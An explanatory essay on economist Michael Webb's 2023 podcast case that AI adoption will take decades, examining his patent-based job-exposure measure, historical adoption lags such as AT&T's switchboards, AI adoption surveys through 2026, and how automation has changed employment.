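# Michael Webb's case for slow AI adoption and the forecasts of rapid automation

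## Michael Webb, the 2023 interview and his measure of job exposure

Michael Webb is an economist who studies how new technologies affect people's work. He devised a way to estimate, from the text of patents, which jobs artificial intelligence could affect. In a long podcast interview in August 2023, he argued that AI would change the economy enormously but would take decades. Other forecasters expect at least as much change within years. Much of this disagreement is about how long firms, hospitals, schools and governments will take to use AI systems, rather than what the systems can do.

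*Exposure* is the degree to which a technology could perform or change a job's tasks, whether or not anyone has adopted it. *Adoption* is the use of a technology by firms and people, and economists call its spread through the economy *diffusion*. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology being able to do a task and being widely used for it. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of demand for a kind of work, because a technology does it instead, and even a highly exposed job may go a generation without it.

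### Who spoke, and what Webb believed

The interview is an episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that address large global problems. *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023) gives the full conversation, which lasts about three and a half hours. Luisa Rodriguez asked all the questions. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's other host, recorded only an introduction and some closing notices. His own views, which partly agree with Webb's, came out separately in February 2025. Nobody debated Webb, but Rodriguez put the case for faster change to him, at one point speaking for "my inner Tom Davidson", a reference to an earlier guest who had modelled how AI might set off a growth explosion.

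Webb earned his doctorate at Stanford University and turned all his research towards AI when he began it in 2014. He spent several years as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then became a senior aide to the British politician Rishi Sunak, where his brief included the economic response to COVID, AI and the science budget. With Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and John Van Reenen he wrote "Are ideas getting harder to find?", a well-known paper that argues steady growth requires ever more researchers. When the interview came out, he was hiring for Quantum Leap, a new organisation meant to train experts quickly, starting with AI safety.

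Webb told Rodriguez that he and his colleagues had once badly underestimated the technology. In 2017 he was working at DeepMind on a forecast of AI capabilities, most of which is still confidential. As an example of a hard task, he proposed writing an undergraduate essay on Michel Foucault, the difficult French philosopher, because writing one had taken up the hardest week of his own degree. Every researcher he asked thought an algorithm would not manage it for a very long time, say until the 2040s. Around 2020 or 2021, by his recollection, he got access to a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI large language model trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. He typed in his old essay title, and the result met his own standard for a decent undergraduate essay.

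He concluded that he could be very wrong by expecting too little, too late. He wasn't sure how far to push the lesson. Progress might continue at its 2017 to 2022 pace, or it might keep accelerating, and he guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. He thought another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was pretty likely within a year or two. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, already seemed to him better than the average human at nearly every task that has text as its input and output and allows a fair comparison.

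Webb expected AI to have large economic effects, though his position is easy to misreport as scepticism. He said that even if all work on larger models stopped that day, refining and applying the existing ones would be enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Among economists, he put himself well towards the end of the range that expects AI to be a very big deal. He recalled that a panel of leading professors, asked whether AI would do much for GDP in the near future, had more or less all said no. He was more cautious than Davidson, and thought it unlikely that output would grow by 30% a year indefinitely, though he would not put the probability of that, or of anything else, at zero. He still expected the world to become "quite unrecognisable" in the coming decades.

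Webb doubted how fast people would adopt AI and, as a result, how fast the economy could grow. His doubt was only about economics, and he set aside war, pandemics and AI systems seizing power. He said he was probably quite pessimistic about some of the subjects he set aside, such as the survival of democracy or a war between the US and China.

The Foucault story is somewhat awkward for Webb. If some of the best-informed people in the world were wrong by two decades about capabilities, there is reason to doubt anyone's sense of how fast adoption will go. The natural reply is that progress in capabilities depends on research results, while adoption depends on budgets, laws and habits, and economists have more than a century of records on how those behave. That reply may well be right, but it needs evidence about adoption, which Webb's best-known research doesn't measure.

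### From patent titles to a score for each job

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) uses patents to measure which jobs a technology could affect. Making that judgement requires knowing both what the technology can do and what people in hundreds of occupations do all day. Earlier researchers had asked experts, or had picked out a few characteristics of jobs by hand and declared that software could handle those. Webb wanted to rely on inventors' judgement instead. He told Rodriguez that filing a patent costs something like $10,000 or $20,000, so people file one only when they are fairly confident of the application. On this view, a technology's patents together form a forecast by thousands of specialists with money at stake. Because patents go back centuries, researchers can also test the method by checking whether it picks out the right jobs for older technologies.

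According to the May 2019 draft, Webb searched the titles and abstracts in Google's patent database for a short list of words for each technology, keeping only the earliest filing of each invention. After that he used only the titles. A title tends to state what an invention is for, while the rest of a patent is full of technical detail about how it works. A parsing program found the verbs and their direct objects in each title and reduced them to their dictionary forms, so "Method for diagnosing diseases" yields the pair (diagnose, disease).

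| Technology | Words that select a patent | Patents | Pairs extracted | Where exposure is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | robot | 114,496 | 54,238 | Low-paid jobs |
| Software | software, computer or program, without terms for chips and circuits | 1,371,026 | 711,214 | Middle-paid jobs |
| AI | neural network, deep learning, reinforcement learning, supervised learning, unsupervised learning or generative model | 16,485 | 8,264 | High-paid jobs |

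For the other half of the match, Webb used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with written descriptions of each occupation's tasks. The same program extracted pairs from those descriptions, usually 20 to 40 per occupation. Since a patent may mention mammals where a job description mentions animals, Webb then grouped all the nouns into broader categories using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. At a suitable level, "recognise economist" becomes a case of "recognise person". A level that is too specific would exclude the general nouns in the job descriptions, while one that is too general would make everything look similar. Webb's main results use one level, and he got qualitatively similar results at three others.

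Each pair $c$ then gets a score for technology $t$, which is simply its share of all the pairs in that technology's patent titles. If $f^t_c$ is the number of times the pair occurs and $C^t$ the set of all pairs for the technology,

$$rf^t_c = \frac{f^t_c}{\sum_{c' \in C^t} f^t_{c'}}.$$

An occupation's exposure is the average score of the pairs in its task descriptions, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. For occupation $i$ with tasks $K_i$, where task $k$ contains the set of pairs $S_k$ and has weight $w_{k,i}$,

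$$\text{Exposure}_{i,t} = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i} w_{k,i} \sum_{c \in S_k} rf^t_c}{\sum_{k \in K_i} w_{k,i}\,|S_k|}.$$

The weights combine O\*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is to the job.

A precision agriculture technician, for example, helps farmers use sensors and satellite data. One of the job's 22 tasks is to analyse geospatial data to determine the agricultural implications of things like soil quality and weather. This task has a weight of 0.048 and yields two pairs. Pairs like (analyse, data) make up 0.469% of all those in AI patent titles, and pairs like (determine, implication) make up 0.837%, so the task averages about 0.65%. Another task, documenting and maintaining records, has nearly the same weight, but its one pair, (maintain, record), scores zero because inventors were not filing AI patents for keeping records. The weighted average over the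 three pairs is 0.43%. Over the six tasks that Webb prints for this job, the average is about 0.24%, and the job still ranks as highly exposed to AI.

The number measures how much of the inventive effort in a field is aimed at the tasks a worker does. It doesn't measure how well a machine does those tasks, so a task could score high because many inventors were trying to automate it and failing.

### Robots, software and then AI

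Webb first checked his scores against other people's research, in the May draft. He compared his AI scores for lawyers' tasks with a careful manual study of legal work by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, and found that the two agreed on 95.4% of the classifications when he weighted tasks by the time lawyers spend on them. His software scores also reproduced the main qualitative findings of David Autor, Levy and Richard Murnane, who had shown in 2003 that computers took over routine tasks, meaning ones a programmer can write out as a sequence of steps. In conversation he mentioned parking attendants, who score high on exposure to software and are now far fewer, and barbers and podiatrists, who score low.

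Webb rewrote the paper under the same title in November 2019 and revised it again in January 2020, adding historical case studies of industrial robots and software. These were a harder test of his measure because they compared it with what happened to the jobs. As those technologies spread, employment and wages fell in the occupations that his method marks as highly exposed to them. This is the best reason to take the measure seriously, because it identified occupations that shrank using only patent titles and job descriptions, without labour-market data.

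Webb told Rodriguez that the jobs most exposed to AI were clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and dispatchers. The least exposed were animal caretakers, food preparation workers, mail carriers, college professors and performers. Chief executives, baristas and home health aides also score low in the May draft. Work that depends on dealing with people had little exposure to any of the three technologies, while analytical work without a fixed routine tended to be highly exposed to AI and much less exposed to software.

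Exposure to robots is highest among the worst-paid jobs and falls as pay rises, while exposure to software is highest in the middle of the pay scale. Exposure to AI rises with pay through most of the range and falls only near the top. In the interview, Webb recalled the peak as the 88th percentile of pay; in the May draft, he placed it at around the 90th.

Webb used this shape to make a prediction about inequality. He applied the relationship between exposure and wages that he had estimated for robots and software to the AI scores, and concluded that AI would narrow the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of wages, as well-paid professionals lost ground, but would not affect the top 1%. Six months earlier, he had warned readers of the May draft not to take his results as predictions of automation or job losses, since an algorithm that diagnoses disease might replace doctors, help them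 diagnose better or push them into other activities. To make the later prediction despite that warning, he openly assumes that AI will follow the historical pattern in which technology replaced workers in the long run.

### What language models did to the rankings

All of this predates ChatGPT. None of the six search terms for AI patents refers to language, and most of the software behind the AI scores learned one narrow job from examples collected for that job. In the May draft, Webb reasoned from this about which tasks would be hard for AI. A company could train a system on old customer enquiries, for instance, but would need new training data as soon as it launched a new product. Four years later he told Rodriguez that large language models were useful for marketing, email, science and coding "out of the box", and that they felt completely different from the AI people had been studying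 in 2018.

A newer measure shows how much difference this made. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published *GPTs are GPTs*. The first "GPTs" in the title refers to OpenAI's models and the second to *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity or computing, which are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. According to Webb, they wrote down what they thought GPT-4 could do, had GPT-4 read the task descriptions and label the ones it could affect, and compared its labels with those of human readers. He said they estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. The most exposed occupations were interpreters, translators, journalists, poets, writers, mathematicians and court reporters.

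None of those is among the five that Webb named from his own paper, as Rodriguez noticed at once. This matters because patents are forward-looking only in a limited sense. A patent filed today may well indicate what firms will be doing with that invention in ten years, but it can't indicate what will be invented next. In AI, the next invention arrived within about three years and changed the list.

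Webb nonetheless saw a striking agreement between the two measures. He said that when exposure is plotted against pay, *GPTs are GPTs* gives "basically exactly the same" curve as his, rising to a peak among upper-middle incomes. He preferred this comparison to one between individual jobs because averaging over many jobs should reduce the noise in both measures. He attributed the noise in his own to the oddities of patents and the noise in the other to the wording of its instructions.

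That is fair, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence than it sounds. The AI scores rest on only 8,264 pairs from patent titles, compared with more than 700,000 for software. Webb also smoothed his curve so heavily that its height at any one level of pay depends on data from about four-fifths of the whole scale. Such a curve shows little beyond the broad tilt, which two measures could share while disagreeing about almost every occupation. The comparison can support the claim that well-paid work is more exposed to AI, old or new, than it was to robots. It doesn't show that either measure ranks individual occupations, such as translator or laboratory technician, correctly.

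The difference between the lists also bears on Webb's argument for delay. He said that many upper-middle-income jobs are heavily regulated, and that doctors, lawyers and accountants have the power to "pull up the drawbridge" against a technology that threatens their pay. That may be true, but none of those three professions is among the most exposed jobs he named from either study, and the newer list consists largely of jobs without such protection. Anyone can publish a poem or a news story without a licence. If exposure to language models is greatest where professional protection is weakest, institutions will slow the change less in those jobs than the pay curve alone would suggest.

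### Which jobs, but not when

Even a perfect exposure score would not show when the technology will be adopted. Webb said explicitly in the May draft that his measure does not capture adoption and is at most a leading indicator of it. The formula does not include the price of the technology, the cost of switching to it, the law or the date. Astronomers get a high AI score, and Webb thought the most likely explanation was that AI is a useful tool for them.

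The score also misses changes that don't come from automating the tasks in a job's description. A railway can replace ticket inspectors by installing barriers, without needing a robot that can walk down a train. Cars ruined the horse-breeding trade without automating any part of it, and they created work for mechanics and roadside restaurants that no list of existing tasks could have included.

Webb's exposure scores don't measure how quickly adoption will happen. When he explained to Rodriguez why patents are forward-looking, he asked her to think of a 20-year adoption curve, with the patent at year zero or a few years before it. The 20 years were part of the illustration and did not come from the patents, so someone who believed in a five-year curve could use the same scores. The prediction about wage inequality would also fit either curve, because it describes a long run of no stated length.

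Two cases from the interview show how much the lag can vary when exposure is close to complete. An automatic telephone exchange existed in 1892, yet the number of human operators in the US kept rising until 1920. By contrast, in 2023 Webb had read of content writers in the US and the Philippines whose employers laid them off less than a year after ChatGPT's release, telling them it was better at the job. Replacing an exchange meant paying for new equipment and reorganising everything the operators did besides connecting calls, while replacing the writers took little more than a subscription. Nobody could have told from a patent title how much either change would require.

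## Why adoption took decades before, and whether it will with AI

Webb bases his case for a long adoption lag on history. Speaking from memory, he told Rodriguez and colleagues that electricity and computing, which he dated from 1894 and 1971, each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption. He also said that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the 20th century, took 90 years to replace its switchboard operators with machines. Research on these cases confirms that the lags were long but differs from his account on several details.

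### Electricity and computing

Webb wasn't sure why economists start counting from 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. The dates come from *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005), which links the first to the opening of a hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls and the second to Intel's first microprocessor. It also applies a rule that an era begins once the technology has a 1% share in the median industry. Both technologies were in use more than a decade earlier. Edison's company had a power station running in New York in 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Webb's 30 years therefore leave out the time each technology took to go from a working product to a 1% share.

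He also said the two adoption curves "sit exactly on top of each other", for industry as well as households. Jovanovic and Rousseau found the match only in households, where they compared the share with electric service to the share owning a personal computer. Across the economy, computing spread more slowly than electricity had. This correction slightly strengthens Webb's case, since it means business adoption didn't speed up over the century.

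Webb's figure of 30 years is roughly right for electricity. Steam engines supplied around 80% of the power driving factory machinery in 1900, according to Devine (1983). *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, so factories got halfway in about 25 years. Webb's other figure for computing is that hardware and software made up only 8% of American capital equipment in 2000. This is a poor measure of adoption, because computers could be on every desk in the country and still be a small part of the value of all its equipment.

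Electricity took decades to produce most of its economic benefit. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright partly attribute the acceleration to a steep rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, which pushed employers to use labour better. Still, judging electricity by the productivity figures of 1915 would have meant underestimating its eventual effect.

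### AT&T's ninety years

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented mechanical call switching in 1889, three years before the date Webb gave. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island, California, in 1978. These dates, from Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), support the 90-year figure. But 32% of AT&T's telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T therefore automated more than half its network within about 20 years of starting, which is the fairer figure to compare with electricity's 25 or 30 years.

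The automatic switchboard was also not ready in 1889. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it didn't save much money or improve the service. The equipment took roughly another decade to match human operators for speed and accuracy. Some of what Webb counted as adoption lag was therefore time spent making the technology good enough. He also said the number of operators peaked in 1920, but the census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross use imply about 140,000 operators that year and nearly 190,000 in 1930.

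Webb found the delay more striking because, in his view, AT&T was a monopoly and could do what it wanted. Regulators did control its prices, but in a way that tended to reward spending on equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation or monopoly explains much of the delay. In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, the first automatic exchanges opened in 1912, and the last manual ones lasted until 1976 in Britain and 1991 in Australia.

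### Why firms wait

A *fixed cost of adoption* is a cost of switching to a technology that stays the same however much the firm then uses it. Suppose automating a telephone exchange costs $10,000 a year in capital charges and an operator costs $1,000 a year. Automation saves money only if it replaces more than ten operators. A city exchange with 200 operators would save $190,000 a year, while a village exchange with one operator would lose $9,000.

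AT&T's actual decisions followed this pattern. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some automatic switching, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Manual switching also became disproportionately harder as a city grew, which gave big cities a further reason to switch. A network of $Q$ subscribers has $Q(Q-1)/2$ possible connections, or more than a billion with only 45,000 subscribers.

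Firms also have to redesign the work around a new machine. Telephone operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped lost callers and handled emergencies, and each of those jobs had to be reassigned or automated. Callers had been asking for exchanges by name, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial before callers could connect their own calls. Factories had to be reorganized too. In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power to the machines, and owners at first just used electric motors to turn the shafts. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because engineers could then lay out the factory on one floor in the order of the work. That usually meant a new building, which made little sense while the old one was still profitable. Paul David made this history famous among economists in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), which Webb recommended to Rodriguez.

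Even a firm that would gain from switching today may gain more by waiting. Suppose adoption costs $1 million now and will cost $700,000 next year. A firm that waits saves $300,000 on the price but gives up one year of benefits. Ignoring interest, it comes out $100,000 ahead if the technology would save it $200,000 a year, and $100,000 behind if the technology would save it $400,000. If the price then falls by another 30%, to $490,000, a firm that would save $200,000 a year should wait a second year, because the $210,000 drop in price is still more than it would save. A technology can therefore spread slowly for a while because it is improving quickly. Webb added that firms that wait also learn from the early adopters' mistakes.

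Webb's remaining causes of delay have more to do with people than with equipment:

- **Liability.** A company has to put things right when its AI makes a mistake, and a large company with an error rate of 0.1% will sooner or later be in the news. Webb thought a novelist could live with errors that would ruin a lawyer.
- **Professional lobbies.** Doctors and lawyers help to decide who may do their work. Webb believed that British doctors had resisted video consultations for years, until COVID left no alternative.
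- **Reluctance to change.** A teacher who has spent years perfecting a marking scheme won't happily hand the marking to software, and Webb was confident that no government could force the matter.

He also expected high prices to slow adoption, since only two or three companies sold the best models and would charge well above cost. These causes are harder to measure than the price of a telephone exchange, and Webb gave examples of them rather than measurements.

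### Webb's own reasons to expect faster adoption

Webb listed so many differences between language models and the earlier technologies that Rodriguez wondered whether the historical comparison still made sense.

Language models can do many kinds of tasks from the start, whereas the personal computer could do only what programmers had written software for. Many of its first buyers wanted it for a single program, the spreadsheet VisiCalc, released in 1979. Programmers took decades to write enough other software to give everyone a reason to own one.

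A language model is also cheap to try. For a fraction of a cent, anyone can type in a request and see whether the model can do the task. OpenAI had already paid the huge fixed cost of training once for all its customers, so the calculation is different from the one for the telephone exchange. If a subscription costs $240 a year and a worker's time is worth $30 an hour, the subscription pays for itself once it has saved eight hours, so adopting it can make sense even for one person working alone. There is also little reason to wait for a better version, because switching to one costs almost nothing.

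Finally, Webb thought language models would cut the cost of changing other software. Large companies depend on old programs that few people understand, and replacing them is slow, expensive and risky. A model that reads every programming language could translate the old code and build new screens that look like the ones staff already know.

Most of these advantages help a person start using AI, but the last would help a whole company reorganise, which is what took so long with electricity.

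### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) by late 2024. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, they found that generative AI had spread faster than the PC or the internet. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* quotes them explaining that people took it up faster at home because it is cheaper and more portable than a PC. It had no such lead at work, and in July 2026 the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still described generative AI as spreading about as fast as PCs did in the 1980s.

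The share of American adults under 65 using generative AI passed half in 2025, reaching 54.6%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. That was less than three years after ChatGPT came out, compared with 30 years in Webb's examples. But the comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because it takes less to count as a user. A household had to pay for wiring to count as an adopter of electricity, or buy an expensive machine to count as an adopter of the PC. Typing one question into a free website is enough to count as a user of generative AI.

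Surveys of businesses give a different impression and disagree with one another. The US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then widened its question from producing goods or services to any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), so the later figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, give the newest figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting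 AI and related technologies?* collects surveys of individuals. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) covers employees, and McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) covers companies' profits.

| What the survey measured | Share | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
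| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 | Gallup |
| Firms in four countries that use AI | 69% | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 | Census, from Kent Applied |
| The same, with 250 or more staff | 40.7% | October 2026 | Census, from Willison |
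| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | 2026 | McKinsey |

The Census rate for all businesses was 17.3% in November 2025, so it rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months. At that pace, it would reach 50% around the start of 2030, about seven years after ChatGPT's release. A straight line is a crude forecast because adoption usually speeds up and then slows down, but this would still be far quicker than electricity or computing.

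AI use is widespread but still mostly light. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but average use is only an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. This is hardly surprising, because doubling what someone got done in those 90 minutes would add less than 4% to a 40-hour week. McKinsey's 37% is higher, but it includes companies with an effect of any size and had not risen since the previous survey.

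The same pattern holds within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that at least one worker in five uses generative AI in 80% of occupations, but in most of those, fewer than half do. Measures of exposure like those Webb helped to develop explain only about half of the variation between workers. Some people use AI for many more tasks than colleagues who do similar work, which looks like the differences in habit that Webb described. Access alone can't explain this, because the tools are so cheap.

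These figures fit Webb's two lists rather well. Where one person can decide to start using it, AI has spread faster than any technology in his examples, but it has so far changed little where a firm would have to reorganise to benefit. That may not be a sign of what will follow, because electricity's effects on productivity were also weak before 1919, and a surge came afterwards.

### Prescriptions and old bank software

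Webb asked Rodriguez whether it would be legal in ten years for a language model to prescribe medicine. Webb thought the technology was already good enough in 2023 and expected doctors' organisations to stand in the way. In January 2026 Utah began a programme in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Renewing a prescription is a much smaller step than writing a new one, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Still, Utah allowed this within two and a half years of Webb's question, which suggests that professional lobbies can lose early on routine work and that the law may change one state and one task at a time.

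Webb's example of old software was an Australian bank that, as he remembered it, had spent more than a billion dollars on an upgrade. Many banks still run on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that few programmers now learn. Webb said that the cost of translating it had "now just disappeared", because GPT-4 could do the work. This was too optimistic, since he had just explained that a bank must also retrain its staff and make sure that no customer's money vanishes during the switch. If translation were 40% of a billion-dollar project and became free, the bank would still have to spend $600 million. Better models can help with testing too, so the saving may grow. But a bank that expects conversion to get cheaper every year also has a good reason to delay it.

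### "AI as Normal Technology" and a reply

The best-known recent statement of a view like Webb's is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect "transformative economic and societal impacts" to take decades (quoted in Tawil 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). They put more weight than Webb did on reliability, meaning that a system behaves consistently and fails in predictable ways. In their tests, models' capabilities improved rapidly over nearly two years, but their reliability improved only modestly. Tawil uses this gap between capability and reliability to explain why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. If a system is right 99% of the time but nobody can tell which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check everything, which would remove much of the saving.

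Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster change. He has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he argues that earlier technologies improved over decades and left people with obvious things to do, whereas AI has improved within a few years and is quickly losing its weaknesses. Tawil makes the commercial argument that an AI system can work around the clock for less than a salary, and that when leading lawyers bill more than $1,000 an hour, their clients and competitors have a strong reason to try it. Firms built around AI from the start could also take business from those that are slow to change.

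Narayanan and Kapoor's reliability tests covered models up to the end of 2025, so newer systems may have narrowed the gap. Their argument about organisations doesn't depend on those tests. Amodei's forecast requires more than capable models, because AT&T had a good machine for decades before installing it in its last exchange.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will need the kind of redesign that electricity needed. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that some important technologies, such as hybrid seed corn and antibiotics, spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. Some researchers expect AI to become a "drop-in remote worker", which would join a company like a new employee, reading the same documents and answering the same emails. If that works, AI will be more like the seed corn, and most of Webb's fixed costs will shrink, but liability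 and licensing will not, since they depend on who is responsible for a mistake.

New firms are a less certain way to speed up adoption. They have no old systems to replace, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. But Jovanovic and Rousseau found that new firms also invested unusually heavily while electricity was spreading, and factories still took 25 years to get halfway through the switch to electricity.

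## How automation changes employment, and what has happened since 2023

A firm that adopts a new technology may need fewer people without total employment falling. Webb gave Rodriguez and colleagues three reasons why automation need not bring mass unemployment. People spend what they save on other things, cheaper products can sell in much larger numbers, and firms can shrink without sacking anyone. All three have happened before. Most of the evidence about AI so far concerns workers in their early twenties, and it is less reassuring for them.

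### The £400 grocery bill

Webb asked Rodriguez to imagine spending £400 a month on groceries, and then machines taking over all farming, food processing and haulage overnight, which cuts the bill to £50. Farmers and lorry drivers would lose their jobs, but everyone else would have another £350 a month to spend. Webb expected them to spend it on things like restaurant meals and therapy, because savings from automation have historically gone to goods and services that need a lot of human work.

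The new jobs may not pay as much in total as the old ones did. Suppose the whole £350 used to pay wages and is now spent in restaurants. If wages make up 60% of what restaurants charge, only £210 goes to wages at first, and the rest goes to suppliers, landlords and owners, who may spend it or save it. Webb made a similar point about housing. If everyone puts the £350 towards a better flat, rents go up, nobody moves, and the landlords decide where the money goes next.

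His historical example was American farming, which provided 90% of jobs in 1790 and provides 1.7% today. This shows that an economy can replace almost all its original jobs, but America took about 170 years to do so. Replacing jobs also requires other work that people can do and machines can't. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, worries that AI could learn new skills faster than displaced workers can retrain. It could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs", he told Transformer in *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

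### Cheaper products and the bank tellers

Automation can even increase employment in the industry it automates, but only if the product still needs some human work and customers buy much more of it when the price falls. Economists measure this response with the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a technology halves the labour needed for each unit and the price falls by 40%. If the elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$, sales are multiplied by $0.6^{-\varepsilon}$, and employment by

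$$0.5 \times 0.6^{-\varepsilon}.$$

Employment rises only if sales more than double, which requires an elasticity $\varepsilon$ greater than $\ln 2 / \ln(1/0.6)$, or about 1.36. With an elasticity of 1, sales rise by 67% but employment falls by 17%. With an elasticity of 2, sales nearly triple and employment rises by 39%.

Webb thought employers might either keep or cut staff when AI made them more productive. If AI let each salesperson bring in £50,000 instead of £10,000, most companies would keep the whole sales force and take the extra revenue. But if it made nurses twice as productive, some care homes would sack half their nurses.

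His main example was the bank teller. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the staff each one needed, so banks opened more branches. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015) summarizes figures collected by the economist James Bessen, which show that teller numbers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread.

That stopped being true more than a decade before the interview. American bank branches peaked at over 90,000 in 2010 and have since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). CUInsight reported that there were 520,500 teller jobs in 2014 and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 480,000 in 2024. The bureau's *Tellers* now gives 339,200 for 2025, about 35% fewer than in 2014, and projects another 13% fall by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports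 a somewhat smaller drop of nearly 30% since 2010.

Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but online banking and depositing cheques by phone gave customers less reason to visit them. Newer cash machines also do more of the work that tellers had kept. Webb was right about how automation can raise employment, but here the effect faded when a different technology replaced the branch.

### Shrinking without sacking anyone

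Webb pointed out that a firm can shrink by not replacing people who retire or leave for better jobs. He used the British term "natural wastage" for these departures. He recalled that half of McDonald's staff leave within six months, so if the company automated its restaurants, it could stop hiring and have no employees within a year. This slightly overstates the speed of the decline, because if half the remaining staff left every six months, a quarter would still be there after a year.

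In an office where 10% of staff leave each year, a hiring freeze takes between six and seven years to halve the workforce. To halve it in two years without redundancies, 29% would have to leave each year. Normal departures can therefore prevent redundancies only if adoption is slow, so this part of Webb's reassurance depends on his forecast that it will be.

Where change is slow, older workers stay and young people go elsewhere. Webb, who had studied British manufacturing, recalled that the number of 25-year-olds working in it fell by 90% between 1990 and 2010, while the number of 55-year-olds rose. He saw the same pattern in two centuries of American farming, where fewer people in each generation took up farming but those who did tended to stay.

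Young people may also turn away from a field too early. Around 2018, press stories about automation often used radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, as an example. Webb believed that by 2023 there was a shortage of them. He suggested that medical students had avoided the specialty because they expected machines to take it over, and that automation had been slower than expected, though he was sure there were other reasons too. Such a shortage raises wages in the job that people expected to disappear.

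Webb granted that some people do badly when jobs are automated. The worst case is someone in mid-career with a well-paid union job in a town with one large employer. If that employer closes, there is no comparable work nearby, and moving is hard because nobody wants to buy the house and the children are in school. People who lose their jobs in large plant closures usually find others, but often at wages about 25% lower, and the loss lasts. Webb suspected that AI would cause less of this because office work clusters in cities. Brookings, an American think tank, similarly notes that the clerical and administrative jobs most exposed to AI aren't especially concentrated in particular places.

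### What happened to the telephone operators

AT&T's switchboards, Webb's example of slow adoption, are also a good test of his claim about turnover. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared American cities that switched to dial telephones at different times between 1920 and 1940. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual operators from one census to the next, because most of these women changed their names when they married.

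After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of the group's employment, but turnover was so high that the loss may have eliminated a potential first job for 10% to 15% of the women in some cohorts.

The women who came later did about as well as Webb would have expected. Their employment rate didn't fall, because more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross wrote that those aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 more often took worse-paid ones. Cheaper telephone calls didn't create the new work, since dial switching raised productivity very little. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women because so many were available. This fits Webb's grocery bill example less well than his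 remark that entrepreneurs have a strong incentive to invent jobs for skilled people whom automation has left idle.

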